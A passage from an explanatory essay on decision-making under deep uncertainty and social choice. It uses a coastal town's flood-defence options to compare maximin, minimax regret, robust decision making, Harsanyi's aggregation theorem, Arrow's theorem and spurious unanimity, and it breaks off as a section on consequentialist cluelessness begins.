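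*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no fixed ranking of options can represent minimax regret because of this dependence. A defender of the rule has to describe what it picks from each possible list, and can then ask for a weaker kind of stability. The economist Jörg Stoye includes a condition of this kind among his axioms for the rule. Adding an option that is not strictly best in any state cannot change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this axiom in a version of the rule for people who will see data before they act. The barrier is strictly best after a large rise, so the axiom allows its addition to change the choice.

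That may be reasonable, because a council that will have to answer to its residents may care how much the town could have saved by building the barrier if the sea rises a lot. But this defence works only if the barrier is a genuine option. A council that uses minimax regret should at least require every proposer to be ready to build what they propose at the stated price.

### The loss nobody can avoid

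Adding the barrier does not affect maximin's ranking of the other projects, because it leaves their worst outcomes unchanged. But maximin has a similar flaw, because losses that the decision cannot affect can change its ranking. Suppose the rise will be small only if an ocean current shifts, and the shift would cost the town's fishing fleet 120 million whichever project the council chose. The outcomes for a small rise become −30, −80 and −95. The worst outcomes are now −60 for the low wall, −80 for the high wall and −95 for the buy-out, so maximin switches from the buy-out to the low wall.

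The loss lowers every figure in the column equally, so the regrets stay the same. It also lowers every expected value by the same amount, so their order does not change. Anderson and Zachary give a real example of the problem, in which much of Britain's home heating may or may not switch to hydrogen. If planners chose how many power stations to build by comparing worst total costs, their choice would depend heavily on the price of hydrogen pipes, even though the number of power stations does not affect whether the pipes are needed.

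Under maximin, a tiny difference between options can also decide the choice if it occurs in a state where every option does badly. Maximin ranks the buy-out above the high wall because the buy-out is better by 5 million after a large rise. It would do so even if the high wall were worth a billion after a small rise.

Anderson and Zachary compared maximin and minimax regret in an imagined choice among three options, with two equally likely states and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.5 for an option picked blindly, 0.343 for maximin and 0.329 for minimax regret. The gap between the two rules is small, and costs in real decisions are not drawn at random, but the result fits the complaint that maximin wastes good opportunities.

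Maximin is still useful to a council that must promise its residents a minimum. The buy-out guarantees a benefit of 25 million, as long as the list of states is complete. Adding options also doesn't change how maximin ranks the existing ones, which makes the rule hard to manipulate in that way. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes what a chooser gives up for this stability. Worst-case expected utility satisfies the independence axiom only when the third option mixed into both alternatives has the same outcome in every state. Minimax regret satisfies independence more generally, but its choices depend on which options are listed.

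Regret also has an advantage when a decision can be divided. Suppose 1,000 houses need flood-proofing, and one house's result does not affect another's. Method A would save between 30,000 and 50,000 per house, and method B between 20,000 and 80,000. Maximin uses A everywhere because 30,000 is the better minimum. Minimax regret uses both. Manski gives the share for B as

(B's best − A's worst) / [(B's best − A's worst) + (A's best − B's worst)]

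which here is 50 / (50 + 30), or 62.5%. The largest possible regret is then 18,750 per house, against 50,000 if the council uses only A and 30,000 if it uses only B. The town would make some mistakes for certain but could not make the same mistake everywhere.

### How two scenarios set an electricity target

Each year, British officials use minimax regret, which they call Least Worst Regret, to help decide how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. They weigh the risk of power cuts against the cost of excess capacity. In the 2015 calculation that Anderson and Zachary examined, each gigawatt of capacity cost £49 million and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000, so an extra gigawatt was worth securing if it would prevent about 2,900 megawatt-hours of cuts.

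The officials considered 19 scenarios, made up of five main ones and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. The rule produced a target of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. The other 17 could have changed a great deal without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

When a decision consists of choosing one number on a continuous scale, and the costs have a suitable shape, at most two scenarios determine the result of either minimax rule, whatever the data. With n numbers to choose, at most n + 1 scenarios do. Planners like these rules because nobody has to defend a probability, and a fixed procedure helps avoid suspicion of favouritism. But somebody still has to decide how extreme the most extreme scenario should be, and Anderson and Zachary think this choice can be as arbitrary as the probabilities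 it replaces.

Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise in which planners agree on some comparisons, such as that an extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it is based on. The planners then calculate the worst case over all probabilities consistent with those comparisons. More scenarios influence the answer, and nobody has to give an exact probability.

British practice has since moved further towards probabilities. The national system operator now models more of the uncertainty statistically, which leaves fewer scenarios for the regret calculation. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the operator's work, endorsed targets of 5.0 gigawatts for 2027/28 and 41.4 gigawatts for 2030/31. For 2027/28, the operator added 0.4 gigawatts to the figure the rule produced, so that the target would be as cautious as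 earlier ones. The panel supported the addition but asked for a more formal way of deciding how much risk to accept.

Ministers also treat the recommended number as advice. The operator recommended 40.1 gigawatts for 2029/30, according to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025). After further adjustments, the minister set a target of 39.4 gigawatts and held back another 1.0 gigawatts for a future auction (letter from the energy department, DESNZ, 2026).

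### Waiting as an option

So far, the council has had to choose at once. Often it can also wait. Suppose a pumping station will be worth 40 million if the town keeps its population and −20 million if it shrinks, and that the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−20) = 10 million. If the council waits a year, at a cost of 4 million, a census will show which way the population is going. The council will then build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

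0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = 16

The gain from waiting comes from being able to drop the project. If the council had already promised to build regardless of the census results, waiting would cost it 4 million and bring no benefit.

The council can reach this conclusion without an exact probability. Let q be the probability that the population holds up. Building now is worth 60q − 20 and waiting is worth 40q − 4, so waiting is better than both building now and giving up the project whenever q is between 10% and 80%. A member who says 20% and another who says 70% would disagree about building today but could both vote to wait. Under minimax regret, the council would also wait, since the largest regret from waiting is only 4. Under maximin, it would abandon the project, since only that option rules out any loss.

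The calculation does require an estimate of how much the council will learn during the year. If the census gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the council will sometimes build when it shouldn't and sometimes fail to build when it should. Waiting is then worth 10, the same as building now. Delay may also cause damage, for example if a storm floods the town before the pumps are in place.

The council must also list what it might learn and how it would respond. The list in this example has two entries, but the year might instead reveal that river water collects behind the planned wall. The pumps could then be worth far more than 40 million, or they could be in the wrong place. The council can't put a value today on a discovery that nobody has thought of. Waiting leaves it free to respond to one, so the true value may be higher than 16, but the calculation can't show how much higher.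 Anderson and Zachary leave waiting and learning out of their mathematics. They assume a single decision at a single time, though they acknowledge that early decisions can open or close later options, and can even make the future they were designed for more likely.

### Good enough, and small steps

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed a rule, which he called satisficing, for people who cannot work through all their options. They set a standard, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it. Simon argued that because people have a limited ability to predict and calculate, their actual decisions are at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal of game theory.

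Suppose the council will accept any project worth at least 20 million at every sea level. The low wall fails this test but the high wall passes, so the search ends and the council saves the cost of studying the buy-out. If the advisers had studied the buy-out first, the council would have chosen that instead. Unlike the other rules, satisficing does not need a full list of options, but it does need a standard. Simon suggested raising the standard when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not.

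Mogensen and Thorstad separate this use of satisficing from a more controversial one. Stopping a search early makes sense when searching takes a lot of time or money. Choosing an adequate option when a better one is already available is harder to justify. The philosopher Michael Slote defended such choices with the example of a dying man who is granted a wish and asks that his family be comfortably off, though he could have asked for more. The example is not very persuasive when applied to a council spending other people's money.

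Some evidence suggests that stopping early can help AI systems too. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven language models questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, and varied how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points, but caused no such drop on questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models, less certain in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

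Another approach is to act in small steps and correct mistakes along the way. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended it in 1959 under the name "muddling through". Officials compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, try one, and deal with problems as they appear, so they don't need to foresee every consequence.

Small steps work when their effects appear quickly, the council can reverse them, and a small version behaves like a large one. A grant for raising houses on stilts meets these conditions fairly well. The council could pay to raise ten houses, see how they hold up over a winter, and change the design. A sea wall does not meet the conditions, because a half-built wall would still let in the sea. A buy-out partly meets them. The council could buy one street at a time, but stopping would not undo the effect of the first sales on the neighbours.

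### Robust decision making

Robust decision making combines several of these ideas with computer simulation. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for wicked problems. In robust decision making, the analyst starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then choosing a plan for it.

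For the town, the process might go as follows:

1. The council, residents and engineers agree on what they want to achieve and how to measure it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this shared work on objectives as the start of the process.
2. They choose some candidate plans, such as the town's three projects.
3. Analysts build a computer model and list what is uncertain, such as the height of the sea, the flow of the river and the price of houses. They give each a plausible range, and the computer tests every plan in hundreds or thousands of combinations.
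4. A search program looks for the conditions that the failures have in common. It might find that the high wall fails mostly when the river is running at least a fifth above its present flow.
5. The participants revise the plan, perhaps by adding a gate for the river, and run the tests again. They then weigh the trade-offs that remain.

In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert used the method to study whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, the study compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Its model simulated many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and each other. Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air (280 parts per million), but others were known only as a range.

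There were far too many combinations to test, so a search program selected 1,611 plausible futures to represent the rest. The analysts then identified the five uncertain inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated each policy's regret. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users wanted different things and either the new technology became much cheaper as it spread or people learned about it by trying it. Finally, the analysts searched the wider range of possibilities for counterexamples.

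At the end of this study, Robalino and Lempert asked how likely serious climate damage and these departures from textbook economics would have to be for the combined policy to be preferable. They found that both had to be at least moderately likely. This approach is useful when people disagree about probabilities, because those who cannot agree on a number may still agree that it is above or below the point where the choice changes.

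The method's developers say that it does not pick the best plan. They do, however, recommend plans that do reasonably well over a wide range of futures, and this can serve as a rule of choice. One version counts the futures in which a plan is good enough. On the town's table, the counts out of three are:

| Good enough means at least | Low wall | High wall | Buy-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
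| 25 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the standard from 25 to 30 moves the buy-out from first place to last. The count also treats every future as equally important. If the analysts split the large rise into two futures, one with trapped river water and one without, the low wall's score would fall from two out of three to two out of four. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that this equal treatment implicitly introduces probabilities. The reply about weights on opinions does not help here, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

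Practitioners often define "good enough" as low regret, which brings back the problem with the barrier. With a regret limit of 50, the high wall passes in all three states before the firm proposes the barrier, but in only two afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard. They point out that if nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, every option would have a regret of zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

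They do see an advantage in counting the futures in which a plan is good enough, rather than those in which it is best. Suppose, by analogy, that 60% of a committee prefers a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefers the tax alone. If someone splits the first policy into two versions, each may get 30% of the votes, and the tax alone wins. If members can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, the two versions don't take votes from each other. Planners can divide almost any policy into versions, so vote splitting is a practical concern.

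### Do such methods improve decisions?

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for meeting several goals in managing a fishery whose future was very uncertain. One group worked with a range of scenarios and the other with forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range. This seemed to be mainly because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

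The experiment shows that the way advisers present uncertainty changes what people choose, but not that the choices were better, unless one already accepts that a robust strategy is the right one. Someone who thought the bad futures very unlikely could call the same choices too cautious.

Evidence from real decisions would be more useful, but robust decision making deals with consequences that take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad concluded in 2020 that the method was too new to have a track record. They also point out that evidence of bad forecasts supports every alternative to forecasting equally, so it cannot show that this one is the best. The case for using robust decision making as a rule of choice therefore rests mainly on argument. The method is easier to defend as a way of finding weaknesses, because a search that reveals the trapped river water helps the council whichever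 rule it then uses to choose.

### A replacement or an extension?

Maximin and minimax regret use the same table as expected utility, with options, states and a value in every cell, but they score each row differently. In many cases they recommend what expected utility would recommend under some set of probabilities. Expected utility would recommend the buy-out only if the council thought a large rise at least 75% likely, so a council that follows maximin here acts as if it expected a large rise.

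However, maximin and minimax regret can pick an option that no expected-value maximiser would choose, whatever the probabilities. Suppose there are two states and three options, worth 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 in both. Both rules pick the third, but one of the first two always has an expected value of at least 50. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three states. The conflict disappears if the council can divide its money equally between the first two options and get 50 in either state. Anderson and Zachary cite a theorem by Alexander Shapiro and Anton Kleywegt that a minimax choice also minimises expected cost under some set of probabilities if options can be blended in this way and costs have a suitable shape. The rules therefore depart furthest from decision theory in all-or-nothing choices, which include many public decisions.

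Manski accepts that without agreed probabilities a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal, and regards this as more honest than claiming an optimum based on assumptions nobody can support. But Manski also says that decision theory deals only with "known unknowns". This limit applies to the worst-case rules too, and they can depend even more on which states are listed. Under expected utility with equal weights for the three rises, trapped river water had to be at least 8.5% likely before the buy-out beat the high wall. Under minimax regret, the council switches to the buy-out once trapped river water is added to the table, even if its chance is one in a million. People who disagreed about probabilities will then disagree about which states to list. Small steps are a partial exception, because the council can respond to harm it never listed if the harm appears while there is still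 time to change course.

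## Adding up what different people want

So far, each cell of the town's table has held one figure, as if the town were a single person. But a project worth 25 million to the town as a whole may please the families on the hill and upset those on the shore. Utilitarians would measure how good each outcome is for every resident and add up the results. The best-known argument for adding people's interests, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

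### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. It has three premises, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out as follows:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The preferences of the "social observer", meaning whoever ranks options on society's behalf, satisfy them too.
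- The observer respects unanimity, a requirement known as the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

Harsanyi concluded that society's expected utility W must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, with positive weights:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

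The proof starts from unanimous indifference. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the observer must rank them equally, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the axioms make its value exactly halfway between theirs, both for each person and for the observer. So when each person's utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries, W must also be halfway between its own two values, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. Only a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant has this property. The other half of the Pareto principle then allows every weight to be positive.

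The result fixes the rate at which one person's gains make up for another's losses. If a two-point gain in a fisherman's utility offsets a one-point loss in a shopkeeper's, it does so however badly off the fisherman is. The observer therefore cannot give extra weight to people merely because their utility is low. An extra pound may still do more good if it goes to a poor person, because it can raise their utility more.

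The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to holding the observer to expected utility theory. Suppose the council can afford to raise only one of two identical houses. Choosing one outright gives the same total as tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both owners a chance. Harsanyi replied that the observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Harsanyi was taking for granted what those standards are.

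Fairness does not give clear guidance here either. One plan might give one owner a utility of 3 and the other 1 for certain, while another uses a coin toss to give one of them 4 and the other nothing. The toss looks more equal beforehand, because each owner's expected utility is 2, but it always leaves a gap of 4 afterwards, compared with 2 under the first plan.

### Where the weights come from

Suppose the town has three neighbourhoods of equal size, and that a typical resident of each would get the following expected utility from each project:

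| | Hilltop | Harbour | Low ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 3 | 0 | 30 | 33 |
| High wall | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Buy-out | 0 | 1 | 90 | 91 |

The buy-out wins easily if a point means the same in every column. But the axioms don't fix each person's zero or unit. If each neighbourhood's scale instead runs from 0 for its least favourite project to 1 for its favourite, the totals become 1.33, 1.67 and 1.33, and the high wall wins. Both calculations satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, so the theorem implies that the council should add the scores but doesn't determine which units to use.

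Several economists have given axioms for using the scale from 0 to 1, an approach they call relative utilitarianism. It avoids having to compare people's feelings, but it treats a hilltop resident's mild preference as equal to another resident's fear of losing a home. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that people can and should make such comparisons. Ng suggests a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This would settle the weights if anyone could count such increases, but a resident who noticed finer differences would count for more, which many people would find unfair.

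In 1953 Harsanyi had suggested another route, in which an observer imagines having an equal chance of being any resident, with that resident's circumstances and tastes. An expected-utility maximiser in this position would choose the option with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later imagined a similar ignorance but rejected the equal probabilities, and argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible. Even if Harsanyi was right about the probabilities, the observer still has to compare being an anxious fisherman with being a contented shopkeeper. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would give different weights to residents' utilities.

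### What the utilities measure

Sen's main objection is that utilities taken from gambles may not measure welfare. Suppose a resident would rather have 500 for certain than an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. The utility of 500 is then more than halfway from the utility of 0 to that of 1,000. The first 500 might do the resident more good than the second, or the resident might only dislike gambling, and the preferences alone don't establish which. The preferences also fit other scales, since the cube of a person's expected utility ranks all lotteries in the same order. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up to social welfare.

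Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote this complaint and try to answer it. They begin with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, as the old utilitarians understood it, and assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. If people's welfare can vary in enough different combinations, it follows that the welfare numbers must match the utilities people reveal in gambles, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

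A follower of Sen can reverse this argument. If caution about gambles isn't a fact about welfare, then nobody can both maximise total welfare and respect people's unanimous choices among risks. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is largely about words. Greaves tentatively holds that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. That may be right about the word, but the council still has to decide whether a resident's willingness to take risks should affect their share of the town's money.

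### Using rankings alone

The council could try to avoid the question of units by asking residents only to rank the projects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It always gives a complete and transitive social ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
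- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails in the town because each option loses to another. The hilltop and the low ground prefer the low wall to the high wall, the hilltop and the harbour prefer the high wall to the buy-out, and the harbour and the low ground prefer the buy-out to the low wall.

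Arrow's conditions exclude information about how strongly people feel and how one person's gain compares with another's. They also prevent the council from using the position of other options as a clue to strength of feeling. Sen later showed that including strength of feeling does not avoid Arrow's result unless it can be compared between people. Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a social utility function built from rankings alone, but it does not apply to the totals in the town's table, because they depend on a common unit.

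### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose an engineering firm offers to build the town a breakwater in the middle of the bay. It will shelter one shore and send the waves onto the other, and where the sand settles will determine which shore is sheltered. The people on each shore are 80% sure that it will be theirs.

| | Sand settles in the north | Sand settles in the south | Expected by its own residents |
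|---|---|---|---|
| North shore | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| South shore | −20 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | |

Both shores approve, even though the town is certain to lose 10. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement "spurious unanimity" when people share a preference but not the reasons for it, as they do here. In his example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international donor no reason for or against paying for the bridge.

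The conflict extends beyond odd examples. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, unless one person dictates the result, no procedure can combine people's probabilities separately from their utilities, choose by expected utility and always respect unanimous preferences. In 1995 Mongin proved a related theorem about two people and an observer who all satisfy Savage's axioms. If the observer respects unanimity, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options but have different utilities, their probabilities must be identical.

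The breakwater shows why. To respect unanimity, the observer has to add up the expected utilities that people calculate with their own probabilities. With equal weights, the total is 4 + 4 = 8. But if the sand settles in the north, the sum multiplies the north shore's result by 0.8 and the south shore's by 0.2, and these multipliers are swapped if it settles in the south. The observer would then value the same gains and losses differently depending on where the sand settled, which Savage's axioms forbid.

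Weakening those axioms does not help much. Mongin and Pivato explain that the conflict remains even if the observer gives up the sure-thing principle and keeps only the rule that an option with a better outcome in every state is better. Adding up the gains and losses still requires the observer to reject the breakwater, even though respecting unanimity requires building it.

### Which agreements should count?

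Most repairs keep the axioms and limit the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who both want a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. It proposes that unanimity should bind the observer only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. It proves that the observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, and the observer's probabilities are a weighted average of the individual probabilities. With equal weights, the observer assigns a 50% probability to each place the sand might settle. At those probabilities, each shore has an expected loss of 5, so the council turns the breakwater down.

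Even shared probabilities can mislead, as Mongin and Pivato show with an example that could easily arise in the town. A drain has cracked, and the chances are 49% that the crack is in the north section, 2% in the middle and 49% in the south. One engineer checks the south section, another checks the north, and neither finds a crack. They haven't spoken to each other, so both think that repairing the two end sections has a 96% chance of fixing the drain. Since they agree on the figure, under the restricted principle the observer should repair the ends. But the crack must be in the middle, which gets only a 4% chance when their probabilities are averaged.

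Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that one theorem should not try to settle both what society should believe, which is a matter of evidence, and how it should weigh people's interests, which is a matter of ethics. They apply the Pareto principle only to bets on events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, residents who disagree about how far the sea will rise can still accept that the tenth decimal place of the measurement has about a one in ten chance of being a 7. Such bets are enough to derive the weighted sum of utilities, and they leave society's probabilities to be settled by other methods.

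Another test is whether any single shared belief could justify everyone's preference. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes it on the ground that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. The breakwater fails this test because it benefits the north shore on average only if the chance of sand in the north is above two thirds, and the south shore only if that chance is below one third.

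The observer can also decline to rank some options. In *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016), each person has a range of plausible probabilities and prefers an option only if it does better at every probability in that range. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. An observer who respects every preference the two governments share may use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

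When the ranges do not overlap, as with the two shores, the observer cannot do this without giving somebody's interests no weight. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle, which applies only where people also agree about how good the possible outcomes are. It allows the observer to use any probability between the extremes, which is 10% to 60% for the two governments and 20% to 80% for the two shores. An observer who keeps the whole range still rejects the breakwater, because the total is −10 at every probability. But the observer cannot say whether to build a project that would gain the town 10 if the sand settled in the north and lose it 10 otherwise, because it is worth building only if the sand is more than 50% likely to settle there, and the range extends to both sides of 50%. The council does at least learn that it needs a study of the sand. *Robust Social Planning* (2025)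 notes that an earlier "belief-neutral" test by Brunnermeier and co-authors also leaves some choices undecided.

### Values without a common scale

People can also be unable to rank two outcomes even when they agree on every fact. Suppose the council can save either the old church or the salt marsh, and a resident who knows both well finds neither more worth saving. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one should make it the better choice. Yet the resident may still be undecided after hearing that the churchyard wall would survive along with the church. No single scale fits these judgments, because it would have to give the church and the marsh the same score, and the church with its wall would then score higher than the marsh.

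The philosopher Ruth Chang says such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) recounts why she doesn't attribute the difficulty to ignorance. Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows how good they taste, but may find neither tastier, even after adding cream to the pie. Chang also thinks the options can be compared, since people do reason their way to a choice between them. In her view, when the other reasons run out, a person can create a new one by committing to one of the options. Some philosophers would call the options incomparable, or the word "better" vague, but on any of these views the resident's ranking may have gaps.

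A set of utility functions can represent such gaps. One function might give the church 60 and the marsh 50, another might give them 50 and 60, and the wall might add 2 to the church in both. The church with its wall then ranks above the church alone, but neither can be ranked against the marsh. Mongin and Pivato report that Danan and two co-authors have extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. A social ranking is therefore still possible, though it has gaps, and the council can drop any option that does worse than another under every function.

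The gaps do carry a risk. The council might trade the church and its wall for the marsh, and later trade the marsh for the church alone. It would then have lost the wall, even though it thought neither trade was for something worse. To avoid this, it has to remember the options it gave up earlier.

Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options on a par, because a machine-learning system needs a single objective function. This is a good argument against a system that must always name a winner, but a weaker one against a system that uses several functions and reports that neither option is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that AI developers usually make people pick the better of two answers. It proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable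 options will look irrational, since the choice may change from one occasion to the next. A council surveying its residents should therefore let them answer "I can't compare these".

Even a person who can rank every option may have values that a single utility function cannot represent. Suppose a resident would not accept the slightest extra risk to the town's graveyard for any amount of money, but otherwise prefers more money to less. This resident's ranking is complete but violates the continuity axiom. Representing it takes two numbers for each option, one for the risk to the graveyard and one for money, with money counting only when the risks are equal.

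### Choices that change what people value

A buy-out may change what the people it moves want. Suppose a family on the low ground now rates staying at 60 and moving inland at 50. After ten years inland, it might rate its new life at 80 and the old one at 30. If the council goes by the present values, it ignores how the family will feel about its life after the move, but if it goes by the later ones, it could defend almost any policy that people eventually get used to. When the council can foresee both sets of values, it can treat them as two utility functions and rank one option above another only when both functions do, so that the ranking is merely incomplete.

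*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences give people knowledge they could not have had beforehand, and may also change their preferences and sense of who they are. If leaving the sea is such an experience, the council faces a harder problem, because nobody can supply the family's later utilities in advance. The council then lacks the numbers for a single social utility function, and it can't use a set of functions either, because it doesn't know which ones to include. Even with a forecast that 80% of movers will say they are content, a family would not know what that contentment would be like.

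Ji also draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguished facing up to a life-changing decision from drifting into its result. Acting in small steps makes drifting more likely. A council that buys out one street at a time could abandon the shore without ever deciding to.

### Letting the residents decide

If no formula can settle these questions, perhaps the residents should talk them over and vote. On this procedural view, a decision is acceptable because of how people reached it, and the council doesn't have to show that it maximises anything. Voting doesn't require a common unit of welfare. It can also commit the town to the church or the marsh when neither is better, much as a person does in Chang's account.

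Mongin separates this democratic principle from the Pareto principle. The people of the small country may be entitled to a bridge they have all voted for, even though their reasons conflict, because the decision is theirs to make. Mongin accepts that conflicting reasons are a problem for democracy too, and thinks "spurious majorities" are common, but does not regard this as a refutation.

Talking before the vote can help with disagreements about facts. The two engineers would find the crack as soon as they compared their findings. People on the two shores might also reconsider when they learn that the other side is just as confident, although people can share all their evidence and still disagree. If the two shores still disagree, the breakwater will pass unanimously.

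Voting on the options in pairs leads back to the circle of majorities. If the council first puts the two walls to a vote and then sets the winner against the buy-out, the buy-out wins. If it starts with the low wall and the buy-out, the high wall wins, and if it starts with the high wall and the buy-out, the low wall wins. Whoever sets the order can choose the result. Residents can also gain by voting against their real preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is sometimes possible under every voting rule that doesn't involve chance, if three or more options can win and no single voter dictates the result.

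A vote also doesn't measure how much people have at stake. In a vote between the two, the high wall beats the buy-out by two neighbourhoods to one, although the wall's total utility is 5 and the buy-out's is 91. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worry that a ruling party might use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to represent only its own voters. They reply that the theorems rely on counting spurious unanimity, and so don't justify a majority in ignoring everyone else.

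Discussion can even produce majority opinions that contradict each other. Suppose three council members agree that a buy-out makes sense only if the sea will rise a lot and the school would survive the move.

| | Will the sea rise a lot? | Would the school survive? | Buy out the homes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
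| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council must buy out the homes if it votes on the reasons, but must not if it votes on the conclusion. It could hold another vote on which method to use, but members who can see what each method would decide will probably vote for the one that gives the result they want.

Someone must also decide who may vote. People in the next village, which would receive the waves that a high wall deflects, have no vote in the town, and neither do the people who will live behind the wall in fifty years. The council can consider their interests, but then it has to estimate those interests and weigh them against the residents' own, which the vote was meant to make unnecessary.

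## Whether expected value can guide someone who counts all consequences

A utilitarian counts all the consequences of a choice, however far away or far in the future, so a benefit to a stranger ten thousand years from now matters as much as the same benefit to someone today. Some philosophers argue that a person who counts consequences this way has no reason to prefer any option to any other. Writers on this question use "expected value" to mean expected utility, where the utility is the total good of everyone affected.

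### Effects that do not fade

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, traces the argument to a 2000 paper by the philosopher James Lenman. If consequences decide which act is best, all of them count, including the many that nobody can foresee. Mogensen illustrates this with a story that the priest Max Tremmel reported. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, said that when they were boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. The rescue looked like an excellent deed. Its consequences were also consequences of every earlier act that affected when Kühberger's parents conceived him.

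Some utilitarians have replied that the effects of an act soon die away. This is hard to believe of any act that changes who is born, because the people born will have effects of their own, and so will their descendants.

A better reply is that expected value was designed for choices whose outcomes are uncertain. If moving a bus stop is as likely to prevent the birth of a future dictator as to cause it, the two possibilities cancel out and the council can ignore them. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished such cases from "complex" ones, in which there are real reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be better, real reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. In complex cases, nothing justifies assuming that the effects cancel.

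### Two charities

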